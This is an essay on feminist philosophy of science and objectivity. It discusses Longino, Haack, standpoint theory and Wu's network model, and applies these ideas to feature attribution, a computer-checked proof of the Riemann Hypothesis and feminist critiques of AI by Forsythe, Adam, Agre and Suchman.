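One worry is that no one can tell good biases from bad ones without an unbiased view to compare them with. Antony thinks we should study which biases lead to knowledge and which mislead. Such a study would rely on biases of its own, but that needn't defeat it. People can check their eyesight by touch and their touch by eyesight even though neither sense is faultless, provided they understand that they can get things wrong.

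### Objectivity as organised criticism

Individuals are often bad at noticing their own leanings, and the philosopher Helen Longino has built an account of objectivity around this fact. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, she starts from the premise that data alone can never settle which theory to choose. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

In the sixteenth century, astronomers looked for stellar parallax, a slight shift in the stars' apparent positions that we should see if the Earth moves round the Sun. They saw none. People who believed that the Earth stood still took this as evidence for their view, while those who believed that it moved concluded that the stars must be very far away. Each side needed a background assumption to treat the observation as evidence.

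Background assumptions are also where social values can get in unnoticed. If everyone in a field assumes that males drive animal societies, nobody will think of it as an assumption. Longino's remedy is to have people around who don't share it. Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, sets out the four conditions that a community has to meet, and the better it meets them, the more objective its knowledge:

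- It has publicly recognised places where people can criticise its claims.
- It takes criticism up, so that its beliefs change in response.
- Its members share standards, including the standard that theories must fit the evidence.
- It treats its members as intellectual equals, apart from differences in expertise, so that no view wins because powerful people hold it.

The claim about the office gained this kind of objectivity when the colleagues argued over the thermometer, though Longino adds conditions. The colleague by the window could correct the reading only because someone listened. Longino can therefore say what was wrong with the old primatology even if every primatologist has a partial view. For a long time, its assumptions had not been exposed to anyone in a position to challenge them.

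Kristina Rolin reports two objections from other feminist philosophers. One is that an account of ideal communities is little use to a scientist stuck in a bad one. The other is that racists or sexists who find themselves in a minority could demand a hearing in the name of diversity. Part of the answer to the second objection is that a community has to listen to criticism but needn't keep taking a view seriously after it has failed under sustained inquiry. A harder problem is that a community can meet all four of Longino's conditions and still agree on something false, so the conditions help us judge how much to trust a claim but don't guarantee that it's true.

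Other philosophers propose testing the values themselves. Elizabeth Anderson holds that values are legitimate in science so long as they don't "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". Sharyn Clough's example is the hygiene hypothesis, which attributes the rise in allergies and asthma to increased cleanliness. She argues that scientists could strengthen the hypothesis by drawing on feminist research into how adults raise small boys and girls, presumably because girls and boys don't get equally dirty. But as Miriam Solomon objects, such tests show only whether a value is fruitful. Morally bad values have sometimes led to good science, and good values to bad science.

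Rolin thinks these approaches all offer something, and she points out that their supporters agree on the main point, that a bias is harmful when it gets in the way of finding significant truths. She has also proposed a contextualist answer, in which people in any inquiry take some assumptions for granted until someone gives a reason to doubt them, and judge views as more or less partial by standards they still share. The engineer and the nurse both accept that the software gets a word right if it writes down what the speaker said. By that standard, a test with speakers from one region is more partial than a test with speakers from several. The nurse might then challenge the standard, because a wrong drug name matters more than a wrong "um". They would have to discuss that, but they would not need a standard that is independent of every perspective.

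Rolin worked this out to defend the idea that less powerful people see some things better, which seemed to clash with the claim that all views are partial. Engqvist (2020) argues in *Bias paradox* that the two claims do not contradict each other.

### A hostile witness

All these replies come from people who think feminism has something to teach the theory of knowledge, but the philosopher Susan Haack (1993) disagrees. In *Knowledge and Propaganda: Reflections of an Old Feminist*, she wrote that the phrase "feminist epistemology" is as incongruous as "Republican epistemology".

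Haack agreed that scientists in biology and the social sciences, most often men, had sometimes accepted poorly supported theories because they took stereotypes for granted. She thought the lesson was to keep politics out of science, and she criticized two of her opponents' arguments for letting feminist politics in.

One was underdetermination, the idea that the evidence may not settle which of two rival theories is true. Haack says that if the evidence can't decide whether men's hunting or women's gathering mainly fed prehistoric communities, scientists should suspend judgement until they have more of it, and aren't entitled to pick the answer that suits their politics. She also considers the more radical idea that rival theories might fit all possible evidence. She replies that this is true at most of theories about things nobody could observe, and who fed whom isn't one of them. If it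 did apply to such ordinary questions, feminists couldn't know which theories serve women's interests either.

The other argument was that values always influence science, so they may as well be good ones. Haack replies that how things ought to be is no evidence of how they are. Even if no scientist can be free of prejudice, it doesn't follow that prejudice is a proper reason for accepting a theory, and we can still try to make science better.

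In the essay, published in Partisan Review in 1993, she also named a mistake she thought was everywhere, the "passes for" fallacy. People who make it notice, correctly, that what passes for fact or evidence often isn't, and conclude that fact and evidence are humbug. Widder's footnote comes close to this. Technologists do pass off many things as objective that aren't, but that is a reason to use the word more carefully. The argument about ranking avoids the fallacy, because its conclusion is only that people have ranked some claims wrongly.

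Haack's objections are weaker against Longino. Haack accepts that when scientists have different preconceptions, competition between prejudice and counterprejudice can help to weed out bad theories. But she warns that choosing scientists to represent women or Black people assumes that everyone in the group thinks alike, a mistake Haraway also warned against. She adds that a community that gives every idea an equal hearing has no way to exclude cranks. Haack and Longino still disagree over whether social values may help to choose background assumptions, as Longino allows, or contaminate science, so that scientists should reduce their influence as far as they can.

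Haack has support from less hostile writers. *Feminism, Underdetermination, and Values in Science* (Intemann, 2005) examines several versions of the claim that feminist values can help to justify a theory. It finds that none of them follows from the gap between theory and observation, then sketches a different defence. Haack's advice to suspend judgement, however, suits prehistory better than medicine. Doctors routinely stop a clinical trial early if the results are dramatic and delay would seriously harm patients, and to do this they have to judge which mistake would be worse. Haack could say that this is a decision about what to do, not about what is true. That seems right, but much technical work consists of such decisions.

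Her greatest fear was a practical one, that people who hear that disinterested inquiry is impossible would feel free to cut corners, because honest inquiry is hard. Haraway had shared that worry.

### Who gets the credit for a loan?

In technical work, the situated part is often a choice someone made before the calculation started. Feature attribution is an example. Engineers use this family of methods to explain the decisions of models that are too complicated to read, by estimating how much each input contributed to the output.

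Suppose a lender receives two credit scores for every applicant, x1 and x2, from two agencies that always agree, so x2 = x1. The lender's program outputs the first score and ignores the second, so f = x1. Both scores are measured from the average, so the program gives the average applicant 0. Carla has a score of 1 from each agency, so it gives her 1. How much of that 1 is due to each score?

A popular answer uses the Shapley value, which game theorists invented to divide winnings among players. The calculation starts with no information about Carla, when the best guess at the program's output is 0. Her scores are then revealed one at a time, and each score is credited with the change in expected output when it is revealed. A score's Shapley value is the average of its changes over both possible orders.

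This leaves open what to assume about a score that hasn't been revealed yet. One option is to preserve the correlation. If Carla's second score is 1, her first must also be 1 because the agencies always agree, so the expected output is 1. The other option is to break the correlation by keeping her second score at 1 and drawing the first at random from all applicants. The program uses only the first score, so its expected output is then 0.

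| Revealed so far | Expected output if we respect the correlation | Expected output if we break it |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| first score only | 1 | 1 |
| second score only | 1 | 0 |
| both scores | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit to first and second score** | **1/2 and 1/2** | **1 and 0** |

If we respect the correlation, whichever score we add first moves the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a half on average. If we break it, the first score moves the output by 1 in either order and the second never moves it, so the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. Both divisions add up to 1, as they should, and anyone who repeats either calculation will get the same result.

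The two ways of counting answer different questions. If an engineer wants to know which scores the program uses, the right answer is 1 and 0, and a half each is wrong. If someone wants to know how much they can learn from each score about what the program will do, a half each is right. A regulator might prefer the method that gives a half each. Suppose the second number recorded a customer's ethnicity, which the program doesn't use but which is closely correlated with the score it does use. Breaking the correlation would give ethnicity no credit.

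Breaking the correlation can also produce strange explanations. Another lender's program might double the first score and subtract the second. It would give every real applicant the same result as before, but the credits would now be 2 and −1. Carla would learn that her good score from the second agency had counted against her, which is true of the formula but doesn't help her.

The statistician Leo Breiman, whose work shaped these methods, instead asked whether deleting a variable would seriously harm a model's predictions. If the lender deleted either score and rewrote the program to use the other, the predictions would be as good as before, so by that test neither score matters.

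Hancox-Li and Kumar used the dispute over correlations to show how mathematical choices can reflect unstated values. The developers of SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values, recommended breaking the correlation when an explanation should be "true to the model" and respecting it when it should be "true to the data". They thought breaking it was best for most purposes. Part of their evidence was a test on a loan model, which measured how much an applicant could lower the risk score by moving one feature to its average. Hancox-Li and Kumar objected that most real applicants can't change one thing about their finances without changing others. They thought the choice of test showed that the developers cared more about the model than about its use.

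They also criticised developers for defending such methods with uniqueness theorems, which show that only one division of credit satisfies certain axioms. The example shows that this defence isn't enough, because the theorem gives a single division only once the expected outputs in the table are settled, and it doesn't settle them. Their objection about applicants has a limit, because respecting the correlation wouldn't give Carla good advice either. She needs to know which of her actions would raise her scores.

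Later work has made part of the complaint precise. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as predicting how the model would respond to a changed input. They advise defining the question exactly and then, in many cases, answering it by running the model repeatedly.

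So the credits are objective in the sense that nobody's opinion affects them once someone has chosen the question. A lender who printed that question next to the numbers would be doing what Haraway asked.

### A proof that a computer checked

Haraway also wrote that rational knowledge doesn't pretend to be "fully formalizable" (p. 590). Mathematics looks like an exception. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to find, all lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

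On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. His checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

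Much of this depended on people. Riemann had to ask the question, and generations of mathematicians had to think it important enough for someone to devote a lot of computing to it.

People also had to translate the question into Lean. The computer checks that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but it can't check that the statement matches what Riemann meant. Some of Lean's conventions would surprise him. For instance, subtracting 3 from 2 among the counting numbers gives 0. Lean also requires every function to have a value everywhere, but Riemann's function has no value at 1. Lean's library of mathematics therefore supplies a stand-in value there, and its formal statement of the hypothesis excludes that point. Only a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean can judge whether such a statement is faithful.

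Finally, 17 million lines are too many for anyone to read, so mathematicians trust the program that checked them, which means trusting the people who wrote it, the machines it ran on and the colleagues who say they ran it. The program could have a bug, but independent checks make this less worrying because, as Longino argues, a mistake is less likely to survive several people working separately.

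But whether the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms doesn't depend on any of these people. The statement would have followed even if the Lean community had refused to certify the proof. If the checker had a bug, everyone might have been wrong about whether the statement followed, but they could be wrong only because there is a fact about whether it does.

People chose the axioms and the rules of logic too, but those who would have chosen differently can still check the proof. Lean's mathematical library, for example, relies on the rule that every statement is either true or false. Some mathematicians reject that rule, but they can agree that the theorem follows from these axioms by these rules. Once the choice of axioms and rules is part of the claim, the claim holds for them too.

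This is a problem for the footnote argument, but not necessarily for feminist philosophers of science, who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, don't claim that knowing "2+2=4" is gendered. Everyone who knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true knows it through particular people and machines, but the primes were distributed the same way before anyone existed to count them. Haraway's demand that people answer for what they see applies to the formal statement and its definitions, which are short enough for a person to read. If they are wrong, the computer won't detect the error.

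## Do people with less power see some things better?

A proof checker gives the same verdict whoever runs it, but some questions seem easier to answer from some positions than from others. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, imagine someone who is thinking of joining an organisation and wants to know whether it is racist. It makes sense to ask the members of colour first, because they are the most likely to have encountered any racism there.

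Standpoint theory makes a general claim of the idea that people with less power see some things better, and Haraway drew on it when she argued for preferring the view from below. Much of the debate about standpoint theory is over how general that claim should be.

### Hartsock, Collins and Harding

In 1983 Nancy Hartsock adapted a Marxist argument about factory workers. A factory owner has little reason to doubt that wages are a fair price for work, since the arrangement benefits him. His workers experience its disadvantages every day, so they are better placed to notice that people made it and could change it. Hartsock thought the same was true of the division of labour between men and women. A husband benefits from believing that women are naturally suited to housework, but his wife knows that people criticise her when she stops doing it, which is evidence that something besides nature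 keeps the arrangement going. Hartsock wrote that women's lives offer a "particular and privileged vantage point on male supremacy".

But women don't all live the same life. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins argued in 1986 that Black women could often see women's oppression more clearly than white women could, because white women's closeness to power could distort their view of their own status. Black women who cleaned and cooked for white families learned the families' secrets without ever belonging to them, and Collins called Black women in such positions "outsiders within". She was in a similar position as a sociologist. Wylie (2012) recounts in *Feminist Philosophy of Science* that Collins found sociologists' assumptions about "the family" didn't match the working-class Black families she knew. Tilton and Toole point out that Collins's account has the same problem as Hartsock's, since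 Black women also differ from one another in class, sexuality and disability.

Sandra Harding turned the idea into advice that researchers should start from the lives of people at the margins and examine themselves as closely as the people they study. She called the resulting standard strong objectivity. Wylie and Sismondo (2015), in *Standpoint Theory, in Science*, explain that it requires people who assess a claim to examine the researchers' interests, institutions and standards as well as the evidence.

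Economists' estimates of national output, for example, used to leave out unpaid work in the home, and in the 1980s some economists objected. An economist who starts from the life of a woman who cooks for a family of five will ask why the figures include a restaurant cook's work but not hers. Checking the arithmetic again would not have exposed this omission. Harding's standard also calls for examining the economists themselves, who may not have noticed the omission because someone else cooked their meals at home.

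### Three versions of the claim

The boldest version of this claim is that belonging to an oppressed group automatically gives a person better knowledge. Critics have often attributed it to standpoint theorists, but Alison Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, doubted that any of them had ever held it. One problem with the claim, as Tilton (2024) points out in *That's Above My Paygrade*, is that some members of oppressed groups sincerely accept the ideas used to justify their oppression.

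On a second version, people achieve a standpoint only by working together to understand their situation. Many women who put up with a boss's advances in the 1960s thought they just had a bad boss. In the 1970s they compared experiences, found a pattern and named it sexual harassment. Each had been through it before then, but none could have said how common it was or how it worked.

If the advantage comes from effort, as this version holds, perhaps a man could achieve a feminist standpoint too. Some theorists say he can't, because being marginalised is necessary for the advantage, though not sufficient. Tilton and Toole think he can, and that a marginalised standpoint is one built around what marginalised people notice, whoever holds it. Their answer seems logically right to me, since a man can read what the women found and reason from it. But on their view experience gives only a head start,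 which is less than Hartsock seemed to promise.

A third version limits the advantage to certain subjects. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a post on a Cardiff University blog, describes it as an advantage in understanding how oppression works, including its causes, because oppressed people tend to have more informative experiences of it, stronger reasons to learn about it and more contact with others who know about it. The philosopher Uma Narayan set narrower limits, because denying people an education is often part of oppressing them. Wylie's example is a worker in one of the foreign-owned factories along Mexico's northern border. She may know exactly how managers squeeze more work out of each shift but lack the information to tell why the factory left West Virginia or whether it will move on to Indonesia.

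Haraway rejects the first version and accepts the second, because she thinks critical work, not identity, produces knowledge. She comes close to the third when she says that subordinate people know about "repression, forgetting, and disappearing acts" (p. 584), the ways powerful people hide their own position. But she wouldn't accept a fixed list of subjects, because she thinks nobody can know in advance which points of view will turn out to be valuable (p. 585).

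Wylie's defence of standpoint theory is similarly cautious. She treats objectivity as a family of virtues that a claim can have, such as fitting the evidence in detail, holding across many cases and explaining what happens. No claim can have all of them to the highest degree. So when she says some people know better, she means their claims do better on some of these virtues for a particular question.

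Her main illustration is Barbara Neely's crime novel *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche, a Black domestic worker, takes a temporary job with a rich white family in North Carolina and works out who is behind a murder. The family talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and she empties their bins. When something puzzles her, she asks Miz Minnie, who hears about the white families' feuds and money troubles from the people who clean their houses. Blanche also reads her employers' characters quickly, because her living depends on it and she has no stake in their good opinion of themselves.

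The novel shows how an advantage could arise, but Neely decided what Blanche would find out, so it can't show how often real people have one. Wylie has better evidence from archaeology. In the 1980s women in the field began asking neglected questions about gender in past societies, and they exposed sexist assumptions in almost every active area of research. Nearly half the people at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, said they had no connection with feminism. Wylie thinks that being women in a very male profession was enough to make some of them notice what their colleagues took for granted. If so, position can sometimes help even people who haven't achieved a standpoint. Wylie and Sismondo acknowledge that it can also do the opposite, because newcomers with a shaky place in a profession may defend its habits fiercely.

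### A model with two drugs

Blanche has an advantage partly because she listens to the family and they don't listen to her. In *Those Who Know Better* (2023), the philosopher Jingyi Wu used computer simulations to isolate the effect of such an imbalance.

Her model fits a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug cures half of all patients. The doctors know that the new one cures either 60 or 40 per cent, and in fact it cures 60. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better. Every round then has the same steps:

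1. Each doctor prescribes the new drug if their confidence is above 0.5, and the old drug otherwise.
2. Each doctor sees whether the patient recovers and tells the others.
3. Each doctor revises their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose a doctor with a confidence of 0.7 prescribes the new drug and the patient recovers. The chance of this was 0.6 if the new drug is better and 0.4 if it is worse, so the doctor's confidence becomes

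(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.42 / 0.54 ≈ 0.78.

If the patient doesn't recover, the same formula gives 0.28 / 0.46, or about 0.61. A second failure in a row lowers it to 0.51 and a third to 0.41, and the doctor goes back to the old drug. Patients on the old drug recover half the time whether or not the new one is better, so their results are not evidence about the new drug. If every doctor gives up on the new drug, they get no more evidence about it and all stay wrong.

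Wu then split the doctors into two groups. Members of the dominant group ignore results from the marginalised group, while members of the marginalised group use everyone's results. The groups don't differ in any other way. She ran the simulation 10,000 times for each combination of settings, with 3 to 18 doctors.

The marginalised group discovered more often than the dominant group that the new drug was better, and discovered it faster. The first result follows from the set-up. If the dominant doctors settle on the new drug, they keep prescribing it, and the marginalised doctors see the results and switch too. If only the marginalised doctors settle on it, the dominant doctors ignore their results. So the marginalised group is right whenever the dominant group is, and sometimes when the dominant group is wrong.

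More surprisingly, the marginalised group also did better than an open community, in which everyone listens to everyone, except on very easy problems. Suppose the first few patients on the new drug are unlucky. In the open community, everyone hears about all the failures and may drop the drug. In the divided community, dominant doctors hear about fewer failures, so some go on prescribing it, and marginalised doctors who had given up learn from those patients that they gave up too soon. The divided community as a whole still found the truth less often than the open one, and more slowly.

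The result is weaker if the dominant doctors discount the other group's evidence without ignoring it completely. Both groups then always reach the same belief, and the marginalised group's only advantage is reaching it sooner.

The advantage also depends on the marginalised doctors seeing everyone's results. Kevin Zollman, whose earlier work Wu built on, says in a comment published with Wu, *Modeling Injustice in Epistemic Networks*, that the model doesn't apply where the marginalised group is shut out of education and so can't see the dominant group's evidence. Wu agrees, and notes that a small group cut off like this may learn worse than the dominant one. The model also assumes that both groups are equally skilled, report honestly and see the same number of patients, though a real dominant group usually has more money for trials.

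The model doesn't represent what it is like to be oppressed, and the doctors in it are learning about a drug, not about how they themselves are treated. Wu points out that the same structure fits scientists at a company who read everyone's published work and keep their own results secret. So the model supports the claim that people who hear more sides can learn better, which applies to both Blanche and the company. It gives little support to Hartsock's idea that subordinate people understand the system that subordinates them. Wu also warns against using the result as a reason to ignore anyone, since ignoring people is unjust and makes the whole community worse at finding the truth.

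### Female monkeys and the people who watched them

Haraway's own evidence was the change in how primatologists described female animals. She expected people to go on disputing the new accounts and didn't say they were simply true (p. 594). But many of the researchers behind them were women, so the case looks like evidence that position matters.

A rival explanation is how researchers took notes. In 1974 the primatologist Jeanne Altmann published a review of methods for recording animal behaviour. Many researchers wrote down whatever caught their eye. Suppose that in one morning a troop of baboons has 10 fights between males and 90 quieter encounters between females, in which one grooms another or takes her place at a feeding spot. Fights are loud, so an observer notes 9 of the 10, but only 9 of the 90 quiet encounters. Half of the observer's notes are then about fights, which were only a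 tenth of the encounters.

Altmann recommended that observers follow one animal at a time, for a fixed period and in an order chosen beforehand, and record everything it does. Fights then take up roughly their real share of the notes, whatever the observer expected to see. According to this explanation, the females had always been active, and a better procedure made observers look at them.

Some of the history fits this well. In 1958 two Japanese primatologists, Shunzo Kawamura and Masao Kawai, reported that young monkeys' social rank depended on their mothers' rank. Both were men, and they found this by learning to recognise every animal in a troop and tracking each one. Wylie also gives much of the credit to field research that systematically documented what females did.

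A rule about whom to watch doesn't tell observers how to classify what they see. Wylie reports an example from studies of hunter-gatherer societies, in which researchers recorded catching small animals as hunting when men did it and as gathering when women did. An observer who followed each person for exactly the same time, using a form with a column for each activity, would have repeated the mistake unless someone questioned how the researchers defined those categories.

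The newcomers brought their own assumptions. The anthropologist Susan Sperling complained in 1991 that the new female primate seemed to have dressed for success and joined a modern corporation. "Langurs with lipstick", she wrote, "are no improvement over baboons with briefcases". (Langurs are a kind of Asian monkey.) Altmann's method also has blind spots, since an observer following one female for ten minutes may miss a rare attack on an infant behind the next bush.

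The two explanations are hard to separate because women entered the field in large numbers while its methods were changing, and Altmann was one of those women. Field studies were also getting longer in the 1970s, and evolutionary biologists were paying more attention to how individual females reproduce. Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, notes that people who argue for more women in science on these grounds usually rely on a causal claim, often without stating it. Testing that claim here would require comparing men and women who used the same method at the same time on the same kind of animal.

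I think procedure better explains why the new picture of female monkeys convinced people who had no sympathy with feminism, since they could follow the same rules and get similar results. Social position may explain why some researchers thought females were worth following and why they distrusted the old categories. The case is good evidence that primatology improved when people with different expectations joined it and could check one another's work, but weak evidence that women saw female monkeys better because they were women.

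### Who gets into the room

Few theorists claim that having less power automatically makes people see better, but people often act as if it does. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a phone call in which Helen, a freelance journalist, offered him a story she had been planning to write. She thought she was the wrong person to write it because she wasn't Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and hadn't grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. His parents had come from Nigeria under an immigration law that favoured skilled workers, and their advantages helped him get into the advanced classes that led to university. He writes that if he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, he and Helen probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

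He argues that the things that get a person into an influential room tend to make them unlike the people they are supposed to speak for. Suppose the hospital that bought the dictation software wants to know whether it works for Scottish staff, and asks a Glasgow-born surgeon who already sits on its committee. The surgeon went to boarding school in the south of England, and the software understands him perfectly, so the committee learns nothing from him about how well it works for the nurse.

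Táíwò calls the result elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control the attention and resources meant for the whole group. He accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory and grants that the person others defer to may well know more than anyone else in the room. But he objects to taking for granted who is in the room. He also doubts that suffering reliably teaches anything, because it can destroy people as easily as it strengthens them.

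Táíwò recommends building new rooms instead, and his example is Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 the city began taking its water from the Flint River, and within a month residents were complaining about its colour and smell. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. Residents worked with outside scientists who had laboratories, and handed out sampling kits to their neighbours. Their results discredited the department's report, which Táíwò says had left out two contaminated samples, and the state later agreed to a settlement of $600 million. Living in Flint gave the residents good reason to suspect the water, but people can't see or smell lead in water, so they needed chemistry to find out what was in it.

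Other philosophers think people should defer in some cases. In *Why You Ought to Defer* (2022), Pearlman and Williams argue that when marginalised people testify about their own experience of marginalisation, outsiders have a duty to believe them unless there is a strong enough reason not to. Táíwò's objection mostly doesn't apply to this duty, because Helen wanted to write about an experience he hadn't had. In *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* (2024), Chamberlain extends the duty to philosophers, who usually think their job is to question everything, and says they should start from trust and keep talking to the people concerned.

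Pearlman and Williams give the example of a non-binary person who says it is harmful to mark gender-neutral toilets with mermaids and aliens. They think a listener who isn't non-binary should accept this without being given reasons. Tilton and Toole reply that a listener who stops there can't explain the problem to anyone else, and probably won't recognise a similar one elsewhere. They would give the testimony special weight and treat it as a reason to find out more.

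Pearlman and Williams separate believing someone from acting on what they say, and hold that a listener who isn't convinced may still have a duty to act. This settles part of the dispute, because changing a sign is cheap and the listener can do it now and ask about the reasons later. But one person's experience can't show whether such signs harm non-binary people in general, because another non-binary person may like the mermaids. Similarly, the hospital could get the nurse a different program on her word alone, but to find out how many of its Scottish staff need one, it would have to ask the porters and cleaners to read the 200 words too.

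## How did the idea reach the study of engineering and AI?

The hospital could find out how well its dictation software works for porters and cleaners by asking them to read aloud, but that wouldn't explain why the engineer had tested it only on speakers from the south of England. From the 1980s onwards, social scientists went into laboratories and software companies to study questions like this, watching people build things to find out what the builders took for granted. Some drew directly on Haraway, while others reached similar conclusions independently.

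### What the knowledge engineers left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did long fieldwork among people who built expert systems. These programs store a specialist's knowledge as rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", and apply them to new cases. To get the rules, a "knowledge engineer", usually a graduate student, interviewed a specialist about how they made decisions.

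Forsythe compared these engineers' idea of knowledge with that of social scientists. Roy sets out the differences Forsythe found in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for a history of computing course at MIT. The engineers thought that the nature of knowledge was obvious and that people either have it or lack it. They thought specialists reason by formal rules, keep everything useful in their heads and can report it when asked, so interviews were enough to collect it. They also assumed that knowledge is the same everywhere, and most of their systems relied on a single expert. Social scientists tend to think that people use a lot of knowledge they can't easily state, and that some of it lies in how a workplace is organised.

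Suppose a knowledge engineer asks a hospital pharmacist how she decides to question a prescription, and she gives him twenty rules about doses and drugs that don't mix. Someone who spent a few weeks in the pharmacy would also notice that she rings the wards more often when new doctors start, and that a porter tells her which patients have stopped eating. She didn't mention the porter because the engineer had asked about pharmacy, so a program built from her rules would leave out what she learns from him.

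Forsythe thought the engineers described their own jobs in the same way. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she reported that they used the word "work" very selectively. A programmer might write code for two hours and spend the rest of the day in a meeting, answering email and showing a new student how to use the machines. If only the code counts as work, the laboratory seems to run on code alone. Forsythe called this omission the deletion of the social. She argued that the engineers were just as selective when they studied a specialist's work, so their systems contained an incomplete version of what the specialist knew.

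Builders already knew that expert systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff": they did well on the cases their rules covered and failed badly just beyond them. Forsythe thought this came partly from the builders' own unstated assumptions, while they saw it as a purely technical problem. If she was right, adding rules from more interviews wouldn't have helped much, because the pharmacist still wouldn't have mentioned the porter.

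Many users resisted expert systems, even ones that worked well technically. Forsythe's *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a collection published after she died in 1997, opens with an essay called "Blaming the User in Medical Informatics". An engineer who believes that a program contains all the relevant knowledge will naturally suspect that the problem is the doctor who won't use it.

One medical system Forsythe studied asked migraine patients about their symptoms before an appointment and gave them an information sheet in everyday language. A doctor who knew her described her findings in the Ferguson Report's *Necessary Reading*. During long attacks, the patients' greatest worry was whether they could die, but most had never asked their doctors. The doctors knew that nobody dies of migraine and thought the question trivial. The team that built the system included two physicians from the migraine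 clinic but no nurses, although the nurses spent more time with patients and explained things to them better. The ethnographers' interviews also suggested that many of the women's migraines might be related to domestic violence, but the builders excluded that possibility.

Four members of the team had migraines. They told Forsythe privately about their pain and fear, and how little medicine had helped, but in meetings they spoke only in their professional roles and never contradicted the physicians, neither of whom had migraines. So the team included people who knew what patients wanted to ask, but they didn't think of that knowledge as something they could contribute. This fits Haraway's view that identity alone doesn't produce knowledge. It also shows how a group can fall short of Longino's condition of intellectual equality without anyone refusing to listen.

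Forsythe shows clearly what the builders left out, but less clearly that these omissions made the systems fail. A doctor might also avoid a program because typing in a patient's details takes ten minutes, or because nobody knows who is liable if its advice is wrong. Forsythe could reply that an engineer who had watched a clinic at work would have known about the ten minutes. Settling this would require comparing systems built from interviews with systems built from long observation. The migraine project suggests that even observation isn't enough if the team ignores the results.

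Roy objects that Forsythe looked at too narrow a group. Elsewhere in AI, researchers such as Randall Davis were writing in the early 1990s that any way of representing knowledge is only a stand-in for the real thing and commits its users to seeing the world in a certain way. Roy thinks the knowledge engineers had a narrow idea of knowledge because their software could store only rules. Forsythe attributes it to the culture of the laboratory, but both explanations could be true, since people had chosen to build software of that kind.

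Roy also predicted that an automated expert would have to learn as people do, through life experience as well as training. AI researchers have since largely replaced the interviews with learning from huge numbers of examples, but people still make many of the decisions. In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, Seaver describes meeting an engineer at a music recommendation company who judged whether his program was working by listening to the songs it chose.

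### Whose common sense?

One way to keep a program from failing abruptly outside its specialty is to give it the everyday knowledge that specialists don't think to mention. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project in Texas whose staff typed common sense into a computer as formal statements. They needed a very large number of statements because they had to enter even obvious facts, such as that people who have died stay dead.

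In her 1998 book *Artificial Knowing*, Alison Adam, a British scholar of gender and computing, used feminist theories of knowledge to ask whose common sense Cyc contained. By default, a statement in Cyc described the world as its builders believed it to be. Adam argued that the outlook of a small group of educated professionals stood in for everybody's, with no sign of whose it was. She also pointed out that Cyc could hold only what people can put into sentences. It left out skills such as calming a baby or washing someone who can't get out of bed, and women do much of that work.

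Her criticism fits some statements better than others. "If you let go of a cup, it falls" is as true for a night nurse in Glasgow as for a programmer in Texas. "People eat their main meal in the evening" isn't true for the nurse, who is about to start work. Nothing in the wording shows that this second statement describes a local custom, so the programmer who types it in has little reason to notice.

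Cyc's builders later divided its knowledge into contexts, so that a statement could hold in one and not in another. Someone could file the sentence about meals under people who work in the daytime. The program would then store the claim together with the position it came from, which is close to what Haraway asked for. Contexts don't fully answer Adam's criticism, since somebody still has to notice that a statement needs one, and people find this hardest with their own habits. But they do show that the problem isn't inherent in writing knowledge as formal statements.

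### A view from above, in code

Philip Agre found an assumption of this kind in his own programs. He earned his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and spent several years trying to reform the field before becoming a social scientist. AI programs of the time usually made a complete plan and then carried it out. Agre thought that people mostly improvise. He wrote a program that moved toy blocks and kept working out afresh what to do next. With some help from Agre, his colleague David Chapman wrote a similar program, Pengi, that played a video game.

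After a few years, Agre saw that both programs represented their worlds as if viewed from directly overhead and infinitely far away. Pengi controlled a cartoon penguin but had no body, so it had no particular location in its world. Any part of the screen could matter at any moment, which made it hard for the program to select what to attend to. This is easier for a real penguin, because what is near it usually matters most. Agre had set out to build an alternative to the standard approach but had unknowingly kept its view from nowhere. This created a technical problem that an engineer would have wanted to reduce even with no interest in feminist theory.

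Agre called for a "critical technical practice", in which people keep building systems while examining the assumptions behind them. When a project gets stuck, they treat the difficulty as a possible sign that the field has misunderstood something. He had found this hard because the only criticism many colleagues accepted was a system that performed better. After trying it himself, he also came to doubt that anyone could break completely with a field's habits.

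### Lucy Suchman on answering for what we build

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked in research at Xerox for twenty years, applied Haraway's argument to engineering most directly. She recounts in *Agencies in Technology Design* that she began by asking what AI researchers assume about human action and turned to feminist theory later. In *Located accountabilities in technology production* (2002), a revision of a 1994 article, she quotes Haraway's hope that people might become answerable for what they learn how to see, and adds "for what we learn how to build".

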